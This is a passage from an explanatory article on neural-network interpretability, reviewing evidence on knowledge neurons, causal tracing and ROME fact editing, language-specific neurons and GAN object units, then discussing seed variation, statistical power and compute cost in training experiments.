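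The model's numbers probably measure something more local than the overall verdict of a review. Radford and colleagues had said that the neuron tracks local sentiment as the model reads. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test review, the accuracy of the classifier with all 4,096 inputs fell from 91.76% to 52.17%.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a handful of MLP neurons express each fact that BERT has learned. They gave the model sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored each neuron by

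Attr = *ā* ∫₀¹ *P*′(γ*ā*) dγ

where *ā* is the neuron's natural activation, *P*(*a*) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the activation *a*, and *P*′ is the rate at which *P* changes. They kept neurons that scored highly on most wordings of the same fact, which left about four per fact.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, so a probability of 50% would fall to about 35%. Doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues instead chose the most active neurons, zeroing them lowered the probability by only 1.5%.

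The first of these results is unsurprising given how Dai and colleagues chose the neurons. The integral adds up all the changes in *P* between zero and the natural activation, so it equals *P*(*ā*) − *P*(0), the effect of zero-ablating that one neuron. They had in effect selected neurons because zeroing them lowers the probability of the right answer, and then confirmed the same effect in their experiment.

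Dai and colleagues' other evidence is more informative. Facts of different kinds shared almost no neurons, with an average overlap of 0.09. The neurons' average activity was 0.485 on new web texts that mentioned Ireland and a hidden "Dublin", and 0.019 on texts that mentioned Ireland without Dublin and had a random word hidden. Because the hidden words differed, the neurons may respond to the kind of answer that the blank calls for. When they tried to replace facts by editing the neurons' outgoing weights, the new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

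In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. They used BLiMP sentences where the model must choose between words such as "that" and "those" before "horses". The search found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones, in the same upper layers where it finds neurons for facts. It found the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun.

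Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words that were not used to find the neuron, such as "several" and "multiple". It also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" can modify a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects how often words occur together rather than a grammatical rule. They argue that the "token expression patterns" held in MLP neurons do not qualify as knowledge.

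The effects were also usually too small to change an answer. Across four sets of grammar sentences, zeroing the neurons reduced accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points. Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended new fact in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

Dai and colleagues have a partial answer to this, because they called their edits a proof of concept and suggested that including more neurons would make the edits more successful. Finding grammar neurons with the same method shows that the method picks out neurons that promote a particular word in a particular context, whether or not the word completes a fact, but it doesn't show that the fact neurons are irrelevant to facts.

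Knowledge neurons thus help the model say "Dublin" in certain sentences, but that doesn't mean they are where it stores the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Later results in larger models, such as the "say a capital" neurons that Arora and colleagues found in Llama, fit this more modest role. Yavuz's capital-city neurons turned out to supply a nearly constant signal, which is a reason to repeat the BERT experiments, setting the neurons to their values on other facts instead of to zero.

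### Locating a fact and editing it

A related claim is about whole MLP layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. It takes three runs of the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
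2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token.

The indirect effect of the restored activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. In GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the running list at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers look up facts about the subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

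To test this, they wrote new facts into one of these layers with a method called ROME. It treats the layer's outgoing weight matrix *W* as a memory that turns a key *k* (the layer's hidden activations at the end of "Space Needle") into a value. To make the model answer "Paris", ROME finds a value *v* that produces this answer and changes the matrix to

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

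*C* describes which keys usually occur, and including it limits how much other facts change. Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, so the layer now returns the new value for this subject.

After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of 7,500 cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. With the original wording, the rate was 22.2% before any edit and only 28.7% after edits to knowledge neurons. ROME worked best in the middle layers, which causal tracing had also identified. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

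In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested, one fact at a time, whether tracing shows where to edit. If it does, edits should work better at layers where the fact has a large tracing effect. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, and many appeared to be stored outside the layers that people usually edit. They then edited each fact at nine layers.

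Causal tracing results did not predict how well edits worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, tracing and editing success had a correlation of −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

The correlation at layer 6 is weak evidence by itself, because ROME's average score there was 99%, which leaves little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, the situation that tracing creates.

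Both sets of findings can be true because they answer different questions. Tracing estimates how much an activation that the model already produces can restore the answer:

*P*(Seattle | noisy subject, clean activation at layer *l*) − *P*(Seattle | noisy subject)

Editing estimates how much a new set of weights can change it:

*P*(Paris | subject, new weights at layer *l*) − *P*(Paris | subject, old weights)

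Suppose the model prefers "Seattle" to "Paris" by a margin of 5, of which layer 17 contributes 4 and layer 6 contributes nothing. Tracing would point to layer 17, but a researcher could still edit layer 6 to add 8 in favour of "Paris". The model would then answer "Paris", even though layer 17 still contributed 4 towards "Seattle". This is easy to do in a transformer because every layer adds its output to the same running total.

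Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer *can* hold a fact, but is little evidence of whether it held the original one. Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Their result doesn't change the average tracing pattern, but it means that successful edits don't confirm that pattern and that tracing isn't a guide to which layer to edit for a given fact.

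Here again, a real effect was taken as evidence for a different claim. This mistake matters for research on neurons too, because in many studies researchers check that they have found the right neuron by changing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Silencing the neuron tests what it was contributing, but driving it to a large new value or rewriting its weights may show only that interfering with it is a convenient way to change the behaviour.

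Niu and colleagues have since found that ROME's edits have little effect beyond the wording they target. After an edit changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with Ottawa. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Meng and colleagues had already warned that ROME's edits work in only one direction.

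### Language-specific neurons

Models that handle several languages have neurons that are active mostly on one or two of them. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, found them with a measure called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each neuron, they recorded the share of tokens in each language on which its activation was above zero, then rescaled these shares so that they add up to 1. If *p*ₖ is the rescaled share for language *k*, then

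LAPE = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

A neuron that is equally active in seven languages scores log 7, or about 1.95, while one that is active on 70% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each of the other six languages scores about 1.15. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, excluding those that were rarely active in any language.

They then set each language's neurons to zero in LLaMA-2 70B, and GPT-4 rated the model's answers to open questions from 1 to 10. Part of their results:

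| Neurons set to zero | Answers in Chinese | Answers in French | Answers in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Each group of neurons matters for its own language, but the effect is not fully specific, since zeroing the Spanish neurons hurt French almost as much as zeroing the French ones did. Some of the specificity comes from how the neurons were selected, because zeroing them changes little in languages where they are rarely active.

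Some of the neurons may respond to writing systems rather than languages. Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, had about a quarter of their neurons in common. When the neurons for Simplified Chinese were silenced, the model answered one question in a mixture of Traditional characters and English. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which also uses LAPE, concludes that multilingual models generally represent script more than linguistic structure.

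LAPE measures which language a neuron prefers, while the practical question is usually which neurons a language depends on. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, tried to find the second kind. Their method starts from the model's output score and passes it backward through the layers, dividing it among the neurons according to how much each contributed. This gives every neuron a relevance *R* for each text. For each language, they then compute the kurtosis of a neuron's relevance values,

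kurtosis = *E*[(*R* − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

where *E* is the average over texts, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *R*. It is high when a neuron contributes little to most texts and a great deal to a few. CRANE picks neurons with a high kurtosis in one language and a low one in the others. This is still only a way to choose candidates, and the test is to set them to zero.

Le and Li did this in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, using a separate multiple-choice test for each language. For the rows marked "random", they silenced the same number of neurons as for the CRANE rows.

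| Neurons set to zero | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by LAPE | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by CRANE | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random (Vietnamese comparison) | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |
| Chinese, chosen by LAPE | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
| Chinese, chosen by CRANE | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Random (Chinese comparison) | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

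Silencing the LAPE neurons had almost no effect on these tests, so a neuron can respond strongly to one language even if the model doesn't need it to answer questions in that language. Silencing the Vietnamese neurons chosen by CRANE had a large effect, but not a very specific one. All three tests have four options per question, so guessing gives about 25%. Silencing these neurons wiped out the model's accuracy above chance in Vietnamese, but also about two thirds of it in Chinese and half in English.

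CRANE failed for Chinese. Intervening on the neurons it selected lowered the Chinese score less than the English and Vietnamese scores, and intervening on random neurons lowered the Chinese score more. This contradicts Le and Li's statement that CRANE beat the other methods in every setting.

Le and Li's best evidence comes from the chat version of the same model. When they silenced the neurons they had found in the base version, without searching again, the Vietnamese score fell from 40.7% to 28.7%, while the English and Chinese scores fell by only two to three points each. However, they report no comparison with randomly chosen neurons for this model. The tests for the three languages also differ in content. The Vietnamese test, Belebele, is available in 122 languages, so Le and Li could have asked the same questions in all three.

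They anticipate the objection that specificity is weak by claiming only that the neurons are selective for a language, not exclusive to it. Their results support this claim for Vietnamese. The earlier study that replaced language neurons' activations with averages from other languages gives stronger evidence that some neurons matter mainly for one language, because matched random changes in that study had almost no effect.

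Other researchers hoped to use such neurons to transfer skills from one language to another. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on tasks in English and tested them in languages such as Hindi and Urdu. During testing, they set the neurons for the test language to values typical of that language, or to unusually high or low values.

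This didn't reliably help. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's largest gain was in Urdu, from 70.0% to 70.4%. Training only the language neurons was no better than training random ones. In question answering, one setting raised Llama's share of exactly correct Chinese answers from 56% to 61%, but others lowered it to 10% or 3%.

Mondal and colleagues conclude that setting the neurons to zero does little harm to performance on the tasks. For question answering, this is true of the neurons they chose with their own method, but not of the LAPE neurons. Zeroing the LAPE neurons lowered Llama's share of exactly correct answers from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. On the sentence task, where the model only has to pick a label, zeroing them lowered the score by at most 1.5 points.

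This difference may explain much of the disagreement about LAPE neurons. They seem to matter when a model has to write in a language and much less when it only has to choose an answer. But one result from Le and Li's own writing test doesn't fit this explanation: silencing the Chinese LAPE neurons slightly raised the score for Chinese answers. Their model was a tenth the size of Tang and colleagues' model, and its Chinese was poor to begin with, scoring 2.4 out of 10.

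The idea that these neurons help transfer between languages is also a separate claim. Even if a model needs certain neurons to write Hindi, increasing their activations may not help it apply in Hindi what it learned in English. Neurons chosen for another property may be more relevant. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons that move a text's representation between a language's own region of the activation space and a region that the languages share. The study reports that these transfer neurons are essential for reasoning, though only some of them are specific to a language.

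### Object units in image networks

Some claims about small groups of units have held up well. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied units (here, channels of convolutional networks) that match visible objects. One of their networks is a generative adversarial network that generates pictures of churches. This kind of network learns to make realistic images by being trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

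Bau and colleagues matched units with objects by comparing the region where a unit was most active with the region where a separate program detected, for example, trees. They divided the area where the two regions overlap by the total area they cover. If a unit's region has 100 pixels, the trees have 150 and 50 pixels are in both, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. This score measured only correlation, and the correlation was often weak, since they counted any score above 0.04 as a match.

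The interventions were much more convincing. Switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels from the generated pictures and left other objects in place. The network filled in the parts of churches that trees had covered. Switching on 20 door units added doors, whose size and style depended on where the researchers switched them on. Doors appeared in plausible places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky or on a tree.

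These results rule out the most common objection to ablation, that the damage is general. They also directly measure what the claim is about, whether trees and doors appear. These units are not the only ones that produce trees, since many tree pixels remained. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), which introduced this approach, switching off units associated with visual defects made the pictures look better, which general damage can't explain either.

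Bau and colleagues also tested a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a given kind of scene. They did the ranking on the training images and measured the effect of removing whole groups on new ones. For ski resorts, the top four units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The task was to tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%:

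| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% |

The 20 units are therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for this task in the trained network. The pattern held for the other scenes. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units lowered accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

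It is harder to judge whether the units are specific to ski resorts. Removing them lowered the network's accuracy over all 365 scenes by only 0.7 points, from 53.3% to 52.6%. But if every scene has the same number of test images, losing ski resorts completely could account for at most 0.27 points of that drop, so accuracy must have fallen on other scenes too, perhaps ones that also contain snow or mountains. That would fit the view that the units detect objects found in several kinds of scene better than the view that they are specific to ski resorts.

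## What does a sound training experiment require, and what does it cost?

Researchers run fewer training experiments than tests on finished networks, largely because training experiments are expensive and easy to get wrong. To measure a factor's contribution to learning, they must train a network at least twice, changing only that factor, and repeat the comparison often enough to distinguish an effect from chance. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, did this for a very small change, one row of text in one training step. They studied whole networks, but the same design could test the role of a neuron.

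### One changed row of text

Speck and Shepard trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters (weights) from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. There were 32 runs, with eight seeds and four conditions. Within each seed, the four runs had the same starting weights and read the same text in the same order, except at step 200 of 9,536. At that step they changed one of the 256 rows in the batch:

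- In one run, the new row contained a passage about Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced Ringo Starr in the Beatles. His full name appears four times in the training text.
- In another, it contained a similar passage about Gizmo Harrington, an invented Beatles pianist whose name never appears there.
- In another, it contained random characters.
- In the last, the original row stayed in place.

Each passage was 194 tokens long and sat inside a row of 1,024 tokens that was otherwise the same for all three.

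The unchanged run is the twin of the other three, meaning that all four are bit-identical up to the moment of the change and no new randomness enters afterwards. Using the same seed doesn't guarantee this, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Speck and Shepard therefore computed a digest of the weights just before the change, a short code that would almost certainly differ if even one bit did. The digest was the same for all four runs of each seed and different for each of the eight seeds.

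Before training any of these models, they wrote down their main test, which was whether the true and invented passages would lead to different loss barriers. A loss barrier, like the error barrier in Frankle and colleagues' experiments, measures how much worse a mixture of two networks' weights does than the networks themselves. The barrier between a changed run and its twin averaged 0.148, and it differed by only 0.007 between the two passages (p = 0.51). With eight seeds, the design had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.032, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

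Loss on the passages themselves, a more direct measure, gave a clearer result. About 50 steps after the change, models that had seen the invented passage had a loss on it 0.039 lower than models that had seen the true one. Models that had seen the true passage had a similar advantage on it, of 0.044. Both advantages appeared in all eight seeds, and each means that the right token typically got about 4% more probability. At the end of training, they were 0.0095 and −0.0093, neither distinguishable from zero.

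The evidence that the models lost what they had learned is stronger for the invented passage. At the end of training, the smallest effect the design could detect with 80% probability was 0.025 for that passage, so it would very likely have detected an advantage of 0.039. For the true passage, the smallest detectable effect was 0.079, and the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.067 to 0.048, which includes the original advantage of 0.044. The models may have forgotten the true passage too, but this experiment can't show that they did.

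### When to measure, and what

Speck and Shepard also measured the straight-line distance between the weights of each changed model and its twin. By the end of training, it was 44.1% of the distance between twins with different seeds, while the loss barrier was only 3.0% of the barrier between different seeds. The effect of one row of text was therefore much larger when measured by weight distance than by loss barrier.

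The timing differed too. When the advantage on the passage was clear, the weights had moved only 0.4% of the distance between seeds. By the middle of training they had moved 40.7%, and by the end the advantage was no longer detectable.

The distance mostly reflects how training amplifies small differences. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network for a while, copied it, slightly altered the copy's weights, and trained both on identical data. Altering a single weight early in training made the two networks diverge, but the same alteration later did not. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, random characters moved the weights about as far as either passage did, so we can learn almost nothing from the distance about what the row contained.

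The two percentages are also not strictly comparable. Networks with different seeds can compute similar things with their neurons in a different order, which increases the distance between their weights and makes 44.1% an underestimate. The barrier between seeds also had limited room to grow, because mixtures of networks with different seeds reached a loss of about 8.1, and guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives 10.8.

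A researcher who prevents a type of neuron from forming faces the same choices. To test whether the neuron helps a network learn faster, the researcher should compare accuracy early in training, but only the final accuracy can test whether the network ends up better. The timing mattered in Chen and colleagues' BERT models, where the benefit of briefly suppressing syntactic attention had disappeared by the end of the longer runs.

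### Variation between seeds

Any change to training will produce a somewhat different network, and so will a new random seed. Variation between seeds is therefore a natural baseline for judging the effect of an intervention.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each size, they added nine training runs to the existing one, for a total of 50. Each seed changed the starting weights and the order of the data. Average accuracy was similar across seeds at most sizes, but individual answers varied. On two science tests, agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An intervention that changes many individual answers may therefore have no more effect than a new seed would.

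Two of the ten largest models were outliers, with sudden spikes in the loss and lower final accuracy. If a researcher had picked two of these ten runs at random and called one "treated" and the other "control", the chance of picking exactly one outlier would have been 16/45, or 36%. In that case, the researcher might have credited an imaginary treatment with a large effect.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, advises setting exclusion rules before the experiment and never excluding a run because of its result. If a penalty on selective neurons makes training unstable, for example, the failed runs are part of the penalty's effect and should stay in the analysis.

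Changing only the starting weights can understate how much results vary. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) varied one source of randomness at a time across five tasks. The choice of training and test examples had the largest effect. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about as much as the order of the data did.

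### How many runs are enough?

Suppose researchers want to know whether preventing praise neurons from forming changes the accuracy of the film-review network. If accuracy has a standard deviation of σ across seeds, and they train *n* networks per condition with unrelated seeds, the difference between the two averages has variance

2σ²/*n*

If they instead use the same seeds in both conditions and compare the two runs of each seed, the variance is

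2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*

where ρ is the correlation between the two runs' accuracies. A lucky seed raises both accuracies, so much of the luck cancels when the researchers subtract one from the other. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, points out that this is worth as much as multiplying the number of runs by 1/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, ten paired runs are as informative as 50 unpaired ones.

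The guide for engineers gives an approximate formula for the number of pairs needed to detect a difference Δ with 80% probability, at a significance threshold of 0.05:

*n* ≈ 8/(Δ/*s*)²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, σ√(2(1 − ρ)), where σ is the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds. The formula is slightly optimistic for small samples, so the table uses exact *t*-tests. The table assumes that σ is one percentage point.

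| Design | Total runs to detect a 1-point difference | Total runs to detect a half-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 34 | 128 |
| Paired, ρ = 0.8 | 12 | 30 |
| Paired, ρ = 0.5 | 20 | 68 |
| Paired, ρ = 0 | 36 | 130 |
| Paired, ρ = −0.36 | 48 | 176 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many runs, except in the smallest samples. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains this kind of calculation for reinforcement learning, but many training studies still don't report one.

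All of these correlations are plausible. Sharma found values between 0.68 and 0.99 in an economic simulation. In a comparison of two ways to fine-tune safety classifiers, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found a correlation of −0.36, so pairing made the result less precise. For Speck and Shepard's barriers, the correlation was close to zero. Kwok and colleagues' result suggests a reason, which is that a small early change can send two runs along such different paths that their shared randomness does little to make their results similar. Twins are still useful then, because only the change can have started the divergence. But researchers should estimate the correlation from a small pilot before counting on pairing to reduce the number of runs they need.

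If the true difference between Speck and Shepard's two passages were as small as the 0.007 they observed, they would need about 130 seeds to detect it. Each seed requires three runs (two passages and a twin), and each run took 9.8 hours, for a total of about 3,800 hours.

More seeds would also not show whether the result applies to other passages. Speck and Shepard used one true passage and one invented passage, which differ in wording as well as truth. Because pairing helped so little, they suggest using additional runs to test new pairs of passages instead.

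### What makes the result interpretable

Even a precise result is of little use if it fits every hypothesis. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) illustrate this with several versions of a claim about feature-selective neurons. The weakest is that these neurons are the "foundation" of how a network functions, which no experiment could refute. A slightly better version predicts that such neurons exist, but they could exist without doing anything important. A more useful version predicts that ablating them will lower accuracy.

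Their strongest version predicts that ablating a neuron selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to its selectivity. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that networks rely more on combinations of neurons, in which case removing a curve-selective combination should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons.

This version is still about a finished network, as Leavitt and Morcos's criticism of ablation implies. A comparable claim about learning might be that if the film-review network needs praise neurons to learn, preventing them from forming will lower its final accuracy by at least two points, and an equally strong sham intervention will not. Researchers would have to give up or revise the claim if accuracy clearly fell by less than two points.

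Researchers also have to check that the intervention worked. If accuracy doesn't fall, the network may not have needed praise neurons, or the penalty may have failed to prevent them. Şahin and colleagues faced this problem when their penalty removed the usual signs of induction heads but the model kept copying. Speck and Shepard's most important check was the early advantage on each passage. Without it, the small differences at the end could have meant that the models had never learned the passages.

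Good controls resemble the real intervention in everything except the feature under study. Speck and Shepard chose true and invented passages that changed the gradient for the whole batch by almost the same amount, within 0.14%. They compared each changed model with its twin, and also compared models that had seen different passages. At the end of training, one group of models differed from its twins by 0.052 in its loss on a passage it had never seen. If they had compared models only with their twins, they could have mistaken this drift for memory.

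Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, the main measure and the analysis before seeing the results. It prevents researchers from trying ten measures and reporting only the one that worked, which is a form of the multiple comparisons problem. Speck and Shepard fixed their main measure and comparison on August 3, 2026, and decided on August 8 that a single main test needed no correction.

However, preregistration doesn't ensure that researchers choose a useful measure. The preregistered barrier showed no difference between the passages, and the early learning appeared only in an analysis that Speck and Shepard added later. That analysis needs confirmation in new runs, although an effect in all eight seeds is unlikely to be chance. They also registered the comparison as one between true and false statements, then reinterpreted it as one between familiar and unfamiliar subjects. They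 used only one pair of passages, which isn't enough to distinguish between these interpretations.

A claim that an intervention makes no difference also needs a margin. The guide for engineers recommends deciding in advance how large a difference would still count as "the same", then checking whether the whole confidence interval falls within that range. For the barrier, the 95% interval from the paired *t*-test was −0.016 to 0.030. This supports the claim that the passages' effects on it differ by no more than 0.03, about a fifth of the average barrier, but not that they are identical.

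### The cost of a run

A standard estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To make its prediction for each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more per parameter.

The table applies this formula to Speck and Shepard's models, the 1-billion-parameter HAPAX models, and a hypothetical frontier model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only those. The dollar figures assume a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and costs $2 an hour. Small models often use chips less efficiently, so their real cost would be higher.

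| Model | Operations per run | Cost per run | Operations for 32 runs | Cost of 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, 2.5 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | $3 | 6 × 10¹⁹ | $80 |
| HAPAX, 1 billion parameters, 41.7 billion tokens | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | $350 | 8 × 10²¹ | $11,000 |
| Hypothetical frontier model | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | $33 million | 7.7 × 10²⁶ | $1.1 billion |

One frontier run would require as much arithmetic as about 13 million of the GPT-2 runs. Good controls also increase the number of runs. A study with a normal condition, three strengths of a penalty and a sham version of each strength has seven conditions, so training each condition with six seeds takes 42 runs.

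Large studies often use only one to three seeds because each extra seed takes as much compute as the first. Researchers can use 10²¹ operations to train four HAPAX models or about 540 copies of GPT-2. Many prefer to train a larger model or test another condition than to repeat a run. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) calls repeating every configuration at every size prohibitively expensive. It uses four seeds only at the smallest size, where the main differences in perplexity were 0.40 to 1.05 and the largest standard deviation between seeds was 0.08.

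For effects that large, a few seeds are enough. But with three pairs of runs, a difference has to be about 3.3 times the standard deviation of the paired differences to have an 80% chance of being detected, compared with 1.2 times for eight pairs. One run per condition gives no estimate of the variation between runs, although earlier studies may give a rough one.

### Cheaper substitutes

Van der Wal and colleagues found that several measures of how well models represent linguistic information changed similarly during training at all five model sizes, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. This is encouraging for researchers who can afford only small models. But the two outliers appeared only at the largest size, and the smaller models temporarily got worse at some tasks while the largest did not. All five sizes are also far smaller than frontier models. Experiments on small models can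 show that a mechanism is possible, but not that larger models learn the same way.

**Branches from a saved checkpoint.** Forked runs save the cost of repeating the early part of training. If *k* copies separate after a fraction *f* of training, the total cost is

*f* + *k*(1 − *f*)

full runs. Four branches that separate 90% of the way through cost 1.3 runs instead of 4. Branching at step 200, where Speck and Shepard made their change, would have saved less than 2%. Branches are therefore cheapest late in training, when the network is least sensitive to small changes, and they can't show what would have happened if the change had come earlier. Ten branches from one checkpoint also share that checkpoint's history, so they show little about how other seeds would respond.

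In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. Their changes, which included adding benchmark answers and texts about fictional entities, affected 1.8% of the training text in total. The run reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies. The experiments could have influenced one another, but a separate test on partly trained models found only negligible interactions.

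Bordt and Pawelczyk's approach works best when each experiment changes a small part of the data and has its own outcome. Testing several penalties on neurons this way would be much harder, because each could affect everything the network learns. The approach also doesn't measure how the results would vary between seeds.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, often takes little enough compute to repeat many times, and *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* used 15 seeds per method. Researchers could, for example, hold a neuron at its average value while a pretrained model learns to recognise sarcasm. This would test whether the neuron helps the model learn a new skill, but not whether the model needed the neuron to learn its existing skills.

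**Influence functions.** These estimate how removing a training example would change a model, without retraining it. Up to a constant factor, the estimated effect of removing example *z* on the loss for a test input *q* is

∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The two gradients ∇*L* show how small changes in the weights would affect the loss on *q* and on *z*. The matrix *H* describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights, so multiplying the gradient on *z* by its inverse estimates where the weights would settle without *z*. Researchers can replace the loss on *q* with another smooth quantity, such as a neuron's activation, to ask which text shaped the neuron.

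The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which large networks rarely reach. Inverting *H* exactly is also impractical, so researchers use approximations. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three of these on language models in *Under the Influence*. They removed the training sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, trained a second model on the rest, and selected test items that only the original model got right. They then checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences contained that pattern or fact.

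At best, 86% of the sentences were counted as correct for phrases such as "there are few cars", but only 30% were for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the best results were 35% and 26% on two collections of text. An ordinary keyword search scored perfectly on reflexives. The other sentences may not all be mistakes, because "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". Only further retraining could show whether it does. The study used 1,730 hours of processor time, with one seed for each amount of training data.

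Checking influence estimates properly can require more runs than the experiment they replace. *LoRIF* (2026) removed 50 examples one at a time from the training data of a small GPT-2 model and repeated this with 50 seeds, which took 2,550 runs.

A common alternative is to train on many random subsets of the data and correlate the predicted results with the real ones. Random variation in training makes even good predictions look worse. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the relation

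observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*)

where *R* is the number of runs per subset and λ is the variance due to training randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For an image classifier, λ was typically 3.43. Perfect predictions would then score only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. By estimating λ and correcting for it, Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer runs.

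Even accurate influence functions would not show whether a network needs a neuron to learn, because they only identify training examples. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies have found that influence estimates only weakly match the effects of removing or reweighting examples in language models. For now, influence functions are most useful for choosing which examples to test by retraining.

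### Choosing a design

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. One successful run may be enough to show that a network can learn without a certain kind of neuron, provided that researchers have confirmed the neurons are absent. Showing that the neurons help on average requires enough seeds to measure an average. The table gives the design that needs the least compute for each kind of claim.

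| Claim | Least costly design that can support it | New training needed |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron's activity predicts a behaviour | Recordings on new inputs | None |
| A trained network uses the neuron | Ablation or patching, with matched controls | None |
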